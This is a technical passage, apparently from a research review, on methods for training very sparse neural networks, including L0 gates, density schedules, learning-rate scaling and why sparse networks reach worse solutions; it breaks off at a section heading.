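In this example, a gate has $\phi=0$, its weight has $\tilde w=0.8$, and the penalty is $\lambda=0.1$. The gate is nonzero with probability $\sigma(1.60)\approx0.83$, so it is exactly 0 about 17% of the time. By symmetry, it is exactly 1 equally often, and it is in between the rest of the time. We also assume that $\partial L/\partial w=-0.5$ for every draw of the gate, so increasing the weight would reduce the loss.

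| $u$ | $s$ | $\bar s$ | $z$ | Weight used, $\tilde w z$ | Gradient for $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 | 0 | +0.014 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.130 | −0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | −0.166 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 | 0.800 | +0.014 |

Gradient descent moves $\phi$ against its gradient, so the two middle draws open the gate further. The other two close it slightly, because clipping makes the loss gradient zero and leaves only the penalty's gradient of $0.1\times0.83\times0.17\approx0.014$. On average, the four draws in this example open the gate, which favours keeping the useful weight.

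A gate that is nearly always closed gets feedback from the loss much less often. If $p_j=0.01$, the loss can affect $\phi_j$ in fewer than one batch in a hundred, while the penalty affects it in every batch. The gradients are correct on average but very noisy. Under top-k masking, by contrast, absent connections get a loss gradient in every batch.

After training, Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and fix each gate at $\min(1,\max(0,\sigma(\phi)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma))$, which is zero only if $\phi$ is below about −2.40. During training, a gate with $\phi$ at this threshold is still nonzero in 31% of samples. If every gate were nonzero 35% of the time, the expected density during training would be 0.35 but the final model would be fully dense, whereas at 30% the final model would have no nonzero weights. The expected density therefore predicts the final density well only if training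 makes most gates almost always zero or almost always nonzero.

### Comparisons with magnitude-based methods

In the original experiments, Louizos and colleagues gave one gate to each neuron or, in image models, to each feature map (the output of one filter), rather than to each weight. For example, they shrank a small digit classifier's layers from 784, 300 and 100 units to 219, 214 and 100, with a test error of 1.4%. Removing whole units saves computation, but interpretability researchers need to remove individual connections.

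Gao and colleagues tried hard concrete gates as an alternative to top-k masking on a toy language-modelling task. One of their two changes to the method was to draw the gates' starting values from a scaled Bernoulli distribution, which has only two outcomes, at a fixed initial density. Louizos and colleagues start all the gates at roughly the same value. The Bernoulli initialisation probably helps because the model starts with a definite sparse structure instead of giving every weight the same chance of being active.

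Gao and colleagues' other change was to stop the penalty from falling below a fixed minimum. Without this floor, a strong penalty often led the model to switch off all its weights, after which it could learn nothing more. Once the penalty reaches the floor, closing more gates no longer reduces it, so the floor also gives some control over the final density.

Even with these changes, the gates gave slightly higher loss than top-k masking at every density tested. I think this is only modest evidence against gates, because the task was a toy one and the team had presumably spent much more effort tuning top-k masking, its main method. But gates are also less attractive because they need special protection against deleting the whole network, while top-k masking needs only a simple sort. The team did no better when it used a similar technique to find circuits in trained models.

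The result agrees with a much larger comparison from before the interpretability work. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) ran more than 4,000 experiments at densities from 0.5 to 0.02. It compared L0 gates, this time with one for each weight, with gradual magnitude pruning and variational dropout, a related method that learns how much noise each weight can tolerate. Its magnitude pruning let removed weights return, so it resembled top-k masking with a falling density.

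One task was English-to-German translation with a transformer, whose dense version scored 27.29 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. L0 gates and variational dropout produced the best models at higher densities, but magnitude pruning did best at very low ones. This is somewhat surprising because magnitude pruning gave every layer the same density, whereas the gates could keep weights where they were most useful. For instance, they kept more weights in the embeddings and feed-forward layers and fewer in attention queries. Magnitude pruning also trained 1.24 times as fast as the gates.

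The other task was ImageNet classification with ResNet-50, where the gates failed completely. Across hundreds of runs, the models either kept their full accuracy and all their weights, or became sparse and did no better than random guessing. Training looked fairly normal until the L0 term began to fall, and then accuracy collapsed. Doubling the training time, changing the temperature and starting with more gates closed did not help. Evci and colleagues omit this failure from their summary of the comparison.

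Gale and colleagues also saw the mismatch between training and final density. When they applied gates to single weights in another image classifier, many weights were zero in any one training step, but none were zero in the final model. Versions that did end up sparse lost a lot of accuracy.

### Why the penalty is hard to control

The most obvious practical problem is that nobody knows in advance what density a given $\lambda$ will produce. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, trained ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, with a wide range of penalties. Density stayed above 0.8 while $\lambda$ rose by several orders of magnitude, then suddenly dropped below 0.4. Some densities may be unreachable with any $\lambda$. For example, if the best achievable losses at densities of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 are 2.0, 2.5 and 2.7, and the penalty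 is $\lambda$ times the density, then a density of 0.5 beats 1 only if $\lambda>1$ and beats 0.1 only if $\lambda<0.5$. No $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions, so as $\lambda$ rises, the best solution jumps from a density of 1 to 0.1.

Loss may not depend on density in this way in real networks, and I suspect that much of the jump occurs because connections depend on each other. If all of a neuron's outgoing gates close, its incoming weights no longer affect the loss, so the penalty closes their gates too. Neurons further back may then lose their last useful outputs. A slightly larger $\lambda$ can therefore remove far more weights than expected, or even all of them, as Gao and colleagues observed.

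Researchers can search for the right $\lambda$, but every trial needs its own training run. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for replacing fixed penalties with constraints throughout deep learning, used a search that aimed for a density of 0.5 and stopped once it was within one percentage point. At a target density of 0.001, an error of one percentage point would be ten times the target.

Gates also take up memory. Giving each weight its own gate doubles the number of trainable parameters and Adam moments. For a 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrix, that adds about 4.2 million gate parameters and 8.4 million moments. Sharing one gate among a group of weights saves most of this memory, but the weights in a group can then only be removed together.

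Randomly sampling the gates causes more trouble at low density. Suppose each of a neuron's 2,048 incoming gates is open with probability 0.001. The neuron then has about two inputs on average, but in about 13% of batches it has none. Its inputs also usually change from one batch to the next. Later layers can't learn to rely on such a neuron until the gates settle into a nearly fixed pattern, but training needs enough randomness early on to find a good pattern.

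### Setting a target density

Gallego-Posada and colleagues keep the gates but replace the fixed penalty with a constraint. If $d$ is the expected density and $d^*$ is the target, they minimize the expected loss subject to $d\le d^*$. The training program treats $\lambda$ as a variable and updates it at every step by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda(d-d^*)\big),$$

where $\eta_\lambda$ is a separate learning rate. The penalty grows as long as the model is too dense and shrinks once it is sparse enough, so nobody has to guess $\lambda$. The constraint can also apply to each layer separately, which would be impractical with a hand-tuned penalty for each of ResNet-50's 48 sparsified layers.

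$\lambda$ can grow so large before the model reaches the target density that it keeps removing weights afterwards. Gallego-Posada and colleagues fix this by resetting $\lambda$ to zero whenever the constraint holds. The reset should matter even more at extreme sparsity. If density exceeds the target by 0.5 on average for 1,000 steps, $\lambda$ rises to $500\,\eta_\lambda$. With a target of 0.001, $\lambda$ can then fall by at most $0.001\,\eta_\lambda$ per step, because density can't go below zero. Without the reset, it would need at least 500,000 steps to return to zero.

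They also got gates to work on ResNets by using a higher learning rate for the gates and stopping weight decay from affecting them. In Louizos and colleagues' formulation, weight decay adds a penalty of $p_j\tilde w_j^2$ for each weight, and closing the gate reduces this penalty. Large weights are therefore under the most pressure to be removed, whereas magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. This may help to explain the earlier failures.

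On ImageNet, the constrained runs ended close to their target densities. The table gives validation error for ResNet-50, which was 23.90% for the dense version. Both methods removed whole feature maps and had a separate target for each layer.

| Target density | Constrained gates | Magnitude pruning | Magnitude pruning, then 20 epochs of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24.97% | 38.74% | 24.68% |
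| 0.7 | 26.98% | 97.78% | 26.14% |
| 0.5 | 27.89% | 99.75% | 29.16% |
| 0.3 | 31.71% | 99.89% | 34.74% |

The gates did better than fine-tuned magnitude pruning at the two lower densities and slightly worse at the two higher ones. This doesn't contradict the comparisons with top-k masking, because magnitude pruning here cut a trained network all at once, while top-k masking lets the network adapt throughout training. Gallego-Posada and colleagues also report achieving both high sparsity and good accuracy in smaller tests with a gate for each weight, contrary to what Gale and colleagues had found.

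The constraint removes the need to choose $\lambda$, but top-k masking never had a $\lambda$ to choose, and the constraint controls only the expected density, which may differ from the final one. The best remaining argument for gates is that they can learn how to divide connections between layers and don't rely on small weights being unimportant. Gao and colleagues' models, in which every matrix has the same density, might benefit from this. But the translation results suggest that the benefit may be too small to make up for the noisier training.

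### Gates in recent language models

Work on language models in 2025 and 2026 has mostly used the constrained version, with gates that remove larger components. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) optimizes masks over parts of the attention and feed-forward blocks and turns the penalty into a constraint, because people deploying a model usually need a specific sparsity. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) uses hard concrete gates to reduce the memory that attention needs for earlier tokens. It raises the target sparsity gradually, usually over more than half of training. When training ends, it fully opens the $k$ gates with the largest parameters and closes the rest. This top-k rule, applied to gates instead of weights, removes the mismatch between training and final density.

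*Automatic Expert Discovery in LLM Upcycling via Sparse Interpolated Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which converts an existing language model into a mixture of experts, removes the randomness by replacing each random gate with its median, both during and after training. The median is zero exactly when the random gate would be closed at least half the time, so the model still gets exact zeros, and it no longer changes at random between batches. However, a gate whose median is zero gets no gradient from the loss, whereas a random gate would still open occasionally and receive one.

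These projects either start from trained models or gate units much larger than a single weight, so they provide little evidence about training a language model from scratch at a density of 1/1000. Gao and colleagues' toy experiment remains the most direct evidence, but it did not use a constraint to adjust $\lambda$ during training.

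## Going from dense to sparse during training

Gao and colleagues start with a dense model and gradually lower the $k$ of top-k masking until the model reaches its target density. This process is called annealing, and a density schedule specifies the density at each step. Annealing lets the model learn while it still has all its connections, so weight magnitudes carry some information before most of the weights are removed. However, the model keeps many of its weights for much of training, which limits how much training computation sparsity could save.

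### Two density schedules

Let $p$ be the fraction of the annealing period that has passed, $d_0$ the starting density and $d_f$ the target. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, introduced a cubic schedule:

$$d(p) = d_f + (d_0 - d_f)(1-p)^3.$$

Usually $d_0 = 1$. The reasoning is that a dense network has many redundant connections, so training can remove them quickly at first but should slow down as fewer remain. Zhu and Gupta updated the mask every 100 to 1,000 steps and found that the exact interval made little difference. Masked weights receive no updates, and the mask stops changing once the density reaches its target.

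Gao and colleagues use a linear schedule instead:

$$d(p) = 1 - (1-d_f)\,p.$$

Their annealing period covers the first 50% of training, or the first 80% for their largest, sparsest models. The density then stays at $d_f$, but the mask can still change.

With a target of 0.001, the two schedules give these densities:

| Share of annealing completed | Linear | Cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.42 |
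| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.017 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 99% | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 100% | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The linear schedule removes the same number of weights at every step, which is a growing share of those that remain. In the last 1% of the annealing period, the density falls from 0.011 to 0.001, which removes 91% of the remaining connections. A neuron with 2,048 input channels goes from about 22 connections to 2. The cubic schedule is much more gradual at the end, taking the last 10% of the period to go from 0.002 to 0.001. The linear schedule's abrupt ending may be one reason Gao and colleagues' sparsest models benefited from a longer annealing period, which spreads the same removals over 1.6 times as many steps.

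The timing of pruning also has to suit the learning rate. Zhu and Gupta found that a network recovers poorly if the rate is already very small when weights are removed, but that if the rate is very high, pruning removes weights before they have settled. When they gradually pruned InceptionV3, an image classifier, to a density of 0.125, its accuracy nearly collapsed, then recovered almost as quickly. It ended at 74.6%, compared with 78.1% for the dense version. The temporary drop was more pronounced in sparser models.

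In Zhu and Gupta's language models, the damage grew as density fell. The models were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, trained on Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus. The medium-sized model had 19.8 million weights and a perplexity of 83.4 when dense. Its perplexity rose to 87.9 at a density of 0.1, 96.3 at 0.05 and 113.6 at 0.025. Starting from a larger model did not always help. The medium model had a perplexity of 85.2 when pruned to 3.0 million nonzero weights, while the large model had 87.8 when pruned to 3.3 million. They therefore recommend starting with a dense model 5 to 10 times as large as the sparse model you want, not 20 times or more.

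Gao and colleagues' sparsest models started with 1,000 times as many weights as they ended with, and widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed still lowered its loss. Tuning may explain part of the disagreement with Zhu and Gupta, who used the dense model's settings at every density and suspected that more tuning would help at densities of 0.05 and below. Gao and colleagues searched for a good learning rate in every experiment and raised the rate as the density fell.

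Both schedules only lower the density. *Cyclical Pruning for Sparse Neural Networks* argues that existing schedules give wrongly removed weights no chance to recover, and proposes a periodic schedule that lets weights removed in one cycle return in a later one. It reports better results than other pruning methods, especially at high sparsity. The idea might also help top-k masking, where a zeroed weight can return only if a single update exceeds the threshold $\tau$. Raising $k$ temporarily would lower $\tau$.

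### Raising the learning rate as the density falls

Gao and colleagues multiply an ordinary learning-rate schedule by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the current number of nonzero weights. The ordinary schedule consists of a warmup, which raises the rate from near zero over the first 1% of training, and a decay, which lowers it again afterwards. Since the team tunes the overall scale of the rate separately, only the relative change matters, and we can write the schedule as

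$$\eta(t) = \frac{\eta_{\text{ordinary}}(t)}{\sqrt{d(t)}}.$$

Reducing the density from 1 to 1/1000 multiplies the learning rate by $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. Most of this increase comes very late in the annealing period. The last column below gives the learning rate relative to its value just after warmup, assuming the ordinary schedule decays linearly to zero.

| Training completed | Density | $1/\sqrt{d}$ | Relative learning rate |
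|---|---|---|---|
| Just after warmup | about 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 49.5% | 0.011 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 32 | 16 |
| 75% | 0.001 | 32 | 8 |

The rate barely changes for most of the annealing period, rises about ninefold in the last tenth of it, and then declines steadily. Gao and colleagues call this a "sharkfin" schedule.

A sparse network needs a larger learning rate because each neuron has fewer weights through which to change its output. Dey, Bergsma and Hestness (2024) derive how much larger it should be in *Sparse maximal update parameterization*. If a neuron has $n$ active inputs, an update changes its output on a given example by $\sum_j \Delta W_{ij}\,x_j$, summed over those inputs. The gradient for each weight on that example is $x_j$ times a factor shared by all the neuron's weights, so the updates tend to push the output in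 the same direction and the terms add up instead of cancelling. Adam also moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, however small its gradient. The output therefore changes by an amount proportional to $\eta n$, and a neuron with a thousandth of the inputs needs a learning rate 1,000 times as large for its output to change equally fast.

This argument gives a factor of $1/d$. If the terms had random signs, their sum would grow only as $\sqrt{n}$, and the factor would be $1/\sqrt{d}$. Dey and colleagues tested their rule on language models with fixed random masks. Combined with larger starting weights for sparser models, the rule kept the best learning rate about the same down to a density of 1/64.

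The rule did not work when Dey and colleagues used gradual magnitude pruning with the cubic schedule. Sparser models needed larger learning rates with no correction, but smaller ones with the full $1/d$ correction. They attribute this to magnitude pruning keeping the largest weights, so that activations and gradients shrink less than they would with a random mask. The right factor for annealed models therefore seems to lie between 1 and $1/d$. The factor $1/\sqrt{d}$, which Xiao and colleagues also chose for SMET, is in this range. These results don't establish that the square root is best at a density of 1/1000, because the pruning tests stop at a density about 16 times higher, and Gao and colleagues use a large $\epsilon$, so their updates do shrink when gradients are small.

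Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree. In *The Journey Matters*, they found that the dense model's learning rate stayed close to optimal for language models at densities down to 0.2. But the square-root factor at that density is only 2.2, and the learning rates they compared were four times apart, so they could easily have missed a shift of that size.

At extreme sparsity, annealing needs this adjustment. When Gao and colleagues used the ordinary schedule without the factor, annealing gave no benefit, probably because a single learning-rate scale then had to serve both a dense and an extremely sparse model. A rate that suits the dense phase is too small once few weights remain, and raising it to suit the sparse phase may make it too large at the start. Searching over the overall scale can't fix this, since it changes the rate in both phases together.

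### A scheduling bug

Gao and colleagues ran their ablations, experiments that change one part of the method at a time, on models with 256, 512 and 1,024 channels. Because of a bug in their code, only the main weight matrices followed the linear schedule. The biases, the embeddings and the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into predictions, went from dense to sparse over a small number of steps in the middle of training. Fixing the bug seemed to make the loss and the interpretability very slightly worse, so the team left the bug in.

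The bug does not show that gradual annealing is unnecessary, because it changed two things at once. The affected weights became sparse abruptly, but they also stayed dense for longer, which could have made up for the abrupt change. If the drop came at the halfway point, their average density over training was about 0.5, twice that of the other weights. The affected weights are also a small part of the model. The vocabulary has only 2,048 tokens, so in a standard transformer with 8 layers and 2,048 channels, the embedding and unembedding matrices hold about 2% of the weights.

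### What annealing costs

Suppose that future hardware could skip every zero, so that the cost of a training step was proportional to the density. The total cost would then depend on the average density over training. If a linear schedule lasts for a fraction $a$ of training, this average is

$$\bar d = \frac{a(1+d_f)}{2} + (1-a)\,d_f.$$

With $a=0.5$ and $d_f=0.001$, the annealing period contributes 0.25025 and the sparse period 0.0005. The average is about 0.25, so even perfect hardware would reduce the work of training at most fourfold. The first half of training would account for 99.8% of the remaining work. The table compares this with other schedules for the same target.

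| Schedule | Average density | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Linear over 80% of training | 0.40 | 2.5-fold |
| Linear over 50% | 0.25 | 4-fold |
| Cubic over 50% | 0.13 | 8-fold |
| Linear over 1% | 0.006 | 170-fold |
| Sparse from the start | 0.001 | 1,000-fold |

When annealing is long, the target density hardly affects how much training compute is saved. With linear annealing over half of training, compute could fall 3.9-fold for a model that ends at a density of 0.01 and 4.0-fold for one that ends at 0.001. The target density matters more when running the finished model, which is sparse from the first token it processes.

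Long annealing currently requires no extra compute. Gao and colleagues use masked-dense training, which multiplies full matrices whether or not they contain zeros, so a step at a density of 1 takes as much compute as a step at 0.001. They have no reason to limit the number of dense steps until someone finds a way to make sparse steps use less compute. They expect annealing to become a "massive cost" if they scale up significantly.

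Long annealing may not be necessary. Gao and colleagues say that annealing over a large part of training helps substantially, but also that schedules in which density falls rapidly over the first few training steps reached similar final test loss. They give no figures for the fast schedules, and it isn't clear how the two statements fit together. Similar loss also doesn't guarantee similarly small circuits. If fast schedules match slow ones on both loss and circuit size, the fourfold limit results from the choice of schedule and isn't a real obstacle to reducing training compute.

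### Whether average density predicts the final loss

The average density may also determine how good the model is. Researchers often predict a dense language model's loss with the Chinchilla scaling law, which depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$. Jin and colleagues propose using the same law for models that become sparse during training, with $N$ replaced by $\bar N$, the average number of active parameters over training:

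$$L = \frac{A}{\bar N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

The constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the formula to training runs. If the formula is right, a sparse model should reach the same loss as a dense model trained on the same data, provided the dense model's size equals the sparse model's average size during training.

Their theoretical argument treats each stage of training as lowering the loss in proportion to the compute it uses, which is nearly true after an early period. With a fixed number of tokens per step, compute is proportional to the number of active weights, so the total loss reduction depends on the average number of active weights. The argument ignores the jump in loss each time pruning removes weights, because these jumps had little effect on the final result in their experiments.

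The main evidence is a set of 30 training runs, in which models started with 58 million, 162 million or 468 million parameters and finished at densities of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The fitted law's predictions differed from the actual loss by 0.016 on average. The errors were smallest for dense models, at 0.007, and largest at a density of 0.4, at 0.03. In a larger test, a model started with 1.14 billion parameters and ended at a density of 0.5. The paper reports a perplexity of 2.44 for this model and 2.46 for a dense model matched to its average size over training, though these figures are probably losses. The two models' average accuracy on a set of reasoning and language tasks was also almost identical, at 42.42% and 42.45%.

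After searching for a good schedule, Jin and colleagues recommend spending 25% of compute on dense training, 50% on removing weights and 25% on training with the final mask. They count compute only for active weights, so a dense step uses five times as much as a step at a density of 0.2. Measured in steps, this split is roughly 10%, 40% and 50%, not far from Gao and colleagues' choice of annealing over the first half of training. Spending half the compute on the dense phase made the loss worse, particularly for the sparsest models, because it left too little for recovery.

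The lowest density in these experiments is 0.2, which is 200 times the density of Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The law cannot hold all the way to zero density. Annealing linearly to zero over half of training would give an average density of 0.25, so the law would predict the same loss as for a dense model a quarter of the size, even though the finished model would have no weights left. An earlier law by Frantar and colleagues, which Jin and colleagues discuss as an alternative, avoids this problem because it uses the number of nonzero weights at the end of training.

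The law already appears to fail badly at a density of 1/1000. It predicts that a model annealed to this density over half of training will match a dense model with a quarter as many weights as it started with, which needs about a quarter of the compute to train on the same data. Under masked-dense training, the sparse model would therefore need about four times as much compute as the dense one, far below Gao and colleagues' estimate of 100 to 1,000 times. The law also predicts almost the same loss at final densities of 0.01 and 0.001, because the average densities over training are 0.258 and 0.251, but Gao and colleagues' models get worse as the density falls. Their models differ from Jin and colleagues' in other ways, such as having sparse activations and embeddings, so the law's failure may not account for the whole gap.

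The fast schedules are also hard to reconcile with the law. Shortening linear annealing from 50% of training to 1% lowers the average density 42-fold. With an illustrative $\alpha=0.3$, this would triple the term $A/\bar N^{\alpha}$, yet Gao and colleagues saw similar loss when the density fell even sooner. At extreme sparsity, the final number of connections therefore seems to matter much more than the average over training.

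## Why sparse networks settle on worse solutions

A sparse network can finish training with a higher loss than a dense one for two reasons. Its few connections may be unable to express a better solution, or a better solution may exist and training may fail to find it. Let $L_{\text{found}}$ be the loss that sparse training reaches, $L_{\text{sparse}}$ the lowest loss possible at the required density, and $L_{\text{dense}}$ the loss of a dense network of the same shape. Then

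$$L_{\text{found}}-L_{\text{dense}}=\underbrace{(L_{\text{sparse}}-L_{\text{dense}})}_{\text{lost expressiveness}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{found}}-L_{\text{sparse}})}_{\text{failed optimization}}.$$

Better training methods can only reduce the optimization term. Nobody can compute $L_{\text{sparse}}$ for a real network, because choosing the best mask and weights together is NP-complete even for least-squares problems (Kuznedelev, Kurtic and colleagues, 2023, *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization*). But the loss of any good sparse network, however obtained, is an upper bound on $L_{\text{sparse}}$.

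A sparse network can never express more than a dense network of the same shape. But a wide sparse matrix can copy a narrow dense one with the same number of nonzero weights by packing its nonzero weights into a single block, and it can also arrange them in many other ways. Gao and colleagues therefore call the larger of two models with equal L0 norm strictly more expressive. Specifying which $k$ of $N$ weights are nonzero takes about $k\log_2(eN/k)$ bits, or 11.4 bits per nonzero weight at a density of 1/1000. This extra freedom helps only if training finds a good arrangement.

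### Good weights exist for the same mask

The clearest evidence of failed optimization comes from Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and compared three networks that share one mask:

- The pruned network starts dense and loses its smallest weights gradually during training.
- The lottery network uses the pruned network's final mask from the first step, and starts from the same initial weights as the dense run.
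- The scratch network uses that mask from the first step too, but starts from new random weights.

The experiments covered densities of 0.2, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02. Pruning barely reduced accuracy at 0.2, and at 0.02 the pruned network still classified 69% of test images correctly. The lottery and scratch networks ended at similar accuracies, well below the pruned network's. Since all three have the same connections, the mask can't explain the difference.

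In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 with a pruned network's mask that kept 20% of the weights. They compared starting from new random weights with starting from the dense run's weights at step 2,000, about the sixth epoch. The pruned network reached 75.60% accuracy.

| Starting weights | Accuracy | Final distance from the pruned network's weights | Predictions that differ from the pruned network's |
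|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from step 2,000 of the dense run | 75.73% | 39 | 9% |
| New random weights | 71.16% | 216 | 20% |

With the same mask, changing the starting point therefore made a difference of 4.6 percentage points. Training from the copied weights led back to a solution close to the pruned one, and the loss did not rise along the straight line between the two. So a sparse network can reach a good solution by ordinary training if it starts in the right region, but here the starting weights came from a dense run. This helps explain why annealing from dense to sparse works, since the dense phase can lead the model to a good region before most connections are removed.

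### Paths between good and bad solutions

The 2019 experiments also examined the loss between these networks. For a starting point $\theta_s$ and an end point $\theta_e$, Evci and colleagues computed the loss of the networks

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_s+t\,\theta_e$$

on 500,000 training images. They tried three starting points: the dense initial weights, the same weights with the mask applied, and new random weights with the mask applied. From all three, the training loss, including its weight-decay term, fell steadily along the straight line to the pruned network. Without the weight-decay term, it rose slightly on the line from the dense start before dropping.

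The loss falls steadily along the line from the start to the good solution, so there is no barrier on that route. But the route is still hard to find, because drawing the line requires already knowing the good solution. An optimizer uses only the local gradient, which may point elsewhere. On the line from the dense start, the loss stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then drops sharply, whereas ordinary training reduces the loss fastest at the beginning.

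Once training has finished, the situation is different. On the straight line from the scratch solution to the pruned one, the loss climbs as high as that of a randomly initialized network. The researchers then searched for a curved way around this barrier, using the quadratic Bézier curve

$$B(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_0+2t(1-t)\,\theta_1+t^2\theta_2.$$

The ends of the curve, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_2$, are the two trained networks, and the search adjusts the middle point $\theta_1$ to minimize the average loss along the curve. When $\theta_1$ was restricted to the weights kept by the mask, the loss along the best curve was much lower than along the straight line, but there was still a barrier. A cubic curve, which has two adjustable points, also had a barrier. When $\theta_1$ could use all the weights, the search consistently found curves with much lower loss, and the loss fell almost steadily from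 the bad solution to the good one.

The failed search for a sparse path suggests that a sparse network gets stuck in places that a dense network could leave. This isn't proof, because the search may have missed a path. Quadratic curves are usually enough to connect solutions in dense networks, so a sparse path, if one exists, must be more complicated.

Lin, Sun and Zhang (2022) supply part of the missing theory in *On the Landscape of One-hidden-layer Sparse Networks and Beyond*, which studies spurious valleys. A spurious valley is a connected region where the loss stays below some level but never approaches its global minimum, and which the network can't leave without the loss first rising above that level. With common smooth activation functions and more hidden neurons than training examples, a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys if it is dense or if only its first layer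 is sparse. If both layers are sparse, spurious valleys can exist however wide the network is.

The final layer matters because a dense one lets each output draw on every hidden neuron. With enough neurons, adjusting the final layer alone can fit all the training targets, and this is a convex problem with no bad minima. This approach is not available when an output is connected to only a few neurons. The models of Gao and colleagues are sparse in every layer, so they resemble this case. However, the theorem assumes a fixed mask and does not establish how often training enters a valley. Training with top-k masking can leave a valley by exchanging one connection for another.

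However, top-k masking does not provide the dense route that the Bézier experiment used. After each update, the program zeroes the extra weights before it measures the loss again. Once annealing ends, the model therefore never runs with extra connections that could carry it across a barrier.

A sparse starting point does little harm by itself. When Evci and colleagues applied the pruned mask only to the initial weights and then let every weight train, ResNet-50 reached its usual accuracy of about 76% at all four densities. With random masks, accuracy held up until about 99.5% of the initial weights were zero, then fell sharply. At a density of 1/1000, 99.9% of the weights are zero, so starting there might harm even a network that can later become dense.

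### Signals shrink when neurons have few inputs

At very low density, training can fail before the shape of the loss landscape even matters, because signals and gradients become too small. Suppose that neuron $i$ has $n_i$ active inputs, and that its weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of its weighted sum is

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_i)=n_i\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

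Standard initialization chooses the weight variance $\sigma^2$ for a dense layer. If a random mask then reduces the density to $d$, the variance of the layer's outputs is multiplied by $d$ on average. At a density of 1/1000, the outputs are about 32 times smaller than intended, and after three such layers without normalization they are about 32,000 times smaller. Gradients shrink similarly during backpropagation, because each neuron's gradient is a sum over its active outgoing weights.

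Multiplying $\sigma^2$ by $1/d$ corrects the average variance of neurons' summed inputs but not the differences between neurons. Under a random mask, the standard deviation of fan-in is about $1/\sqrt{c}$ of its mean $c$, which is 10% for a mean of 100 but 71% for a mean of 2. A neuron with five inputs then receives five times the variance of a neuron with one. Evci and colleagues therefore set the weight variance separately for each neuron, to $2/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the neuron's fan-in. The factor of 2 compensates for ReLU zeroing about half of a layer's outputs.

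They tested the methods on LeNet5, a small digit classifier, at a density of 0.02. Pruning a dense model gave 96.5% accuracy.

| Training method | Dense initialization | Variance set by layer density | Variance set by each neuron's fan-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask | 11.4% | 56.5% | 90.0% |
| RigL | 11.4% | 62.3% | 96.7% |

An accuracy of 11.4% is no better than guessing. With the layer-wide correction, accuracy had standard deviations of around 40 points across runs. At the higher density of 0.05, networks with a fixed mask reached 96.6% with the layer-wide correction and 97.7% with the per-neuron one, so uneven fan-in seems to matter more when neurons have fewer inputs.

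On ResNet-50 at a density of 0.2 with a fixed mask, all three initializations reached 70.6% to 70.7% accuracy, so poor initialization can't explain the ResNet-50 results above. ResNet-50 has skip connections, which carry signals around each block, and batch normalization, which rescales each feature map to a standard size. Transformers also have skip connections, but their normalization usually divides a whole vector by one number, which restores the vector's overall size without evening out the differences between channels.

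Gao and colleagues' models start dense, so standard initialization suits them at first. Their signals shrink later, as the density falls, but they shrink less than under a random mask because top-k masking keeps the largest weights. If the weights followed a Gaussian distribution, the largest 0.1% would account for 1.3% of the sum of squared weights. Keeping only those weights would reduce signals to about 11% of their original size, compared with 3% for a random 0.1%. Trained weights needn't be Gaussian, but this example shows why a correction designed for random masks is too strong for top-k masks.

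### One learning rate for every density

Initialization controls only the first step. The sparse maximal update parameterization of Dey and colleagues also keeps later updates at the right size. It extends a method that lets researchers tune a narrow model and reuse the settings on a wide one. Three quantities should not depend on width or density: the typical size of a layer's outputs, the size of the gradients that reach its inputs, and the change in its outputs after one update. If $m_w$ and $m_d$ are the width and density relative to a model with well-tuned settings, then for hidden layers trained with Adam this requires

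$$\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{base}}}{m_w m_d},\qquad \eta=\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{m_w m_d}.$$

At fixed width, the learning rate and the initial variance both scale by the factor of $1/d$ described earlier. With both corrections, the best base learning rate stayed near $2^{-6}$ at every density tested. Correcting only one was not enough. The product $m_w m_d$ is proportional to the number of nonzero weights per neuron, so a wider, sparser model with the same average fan-in can keep its old settings. Widening a model while fixing its total number of nonzero weights lowers the fan-in, so the best learning rate should rise.

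In the largest test, language models with 610 million parameters were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At a density of about 0.008, the new parameterization gave 11.9% lower loss than standard settings and 1.9% lower loss than the version that corrects only for width. The 11.9% gap arises mostly because settings tuned for a dense model suit a sparse one badly. In smaller models, where the researchers chose the best learning rate separately for each method and density, the average advantages were only 0.8% and 2.1%. The main benefit is therefore that tuning takes less compute, although some past comparisons may have made sparse training look worse than it is by reusing dense settings.

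Because the rule overcorrects under gradual magnitude pruning, annealed models still need their own tuning.

### Whether weak gradients explain the gap

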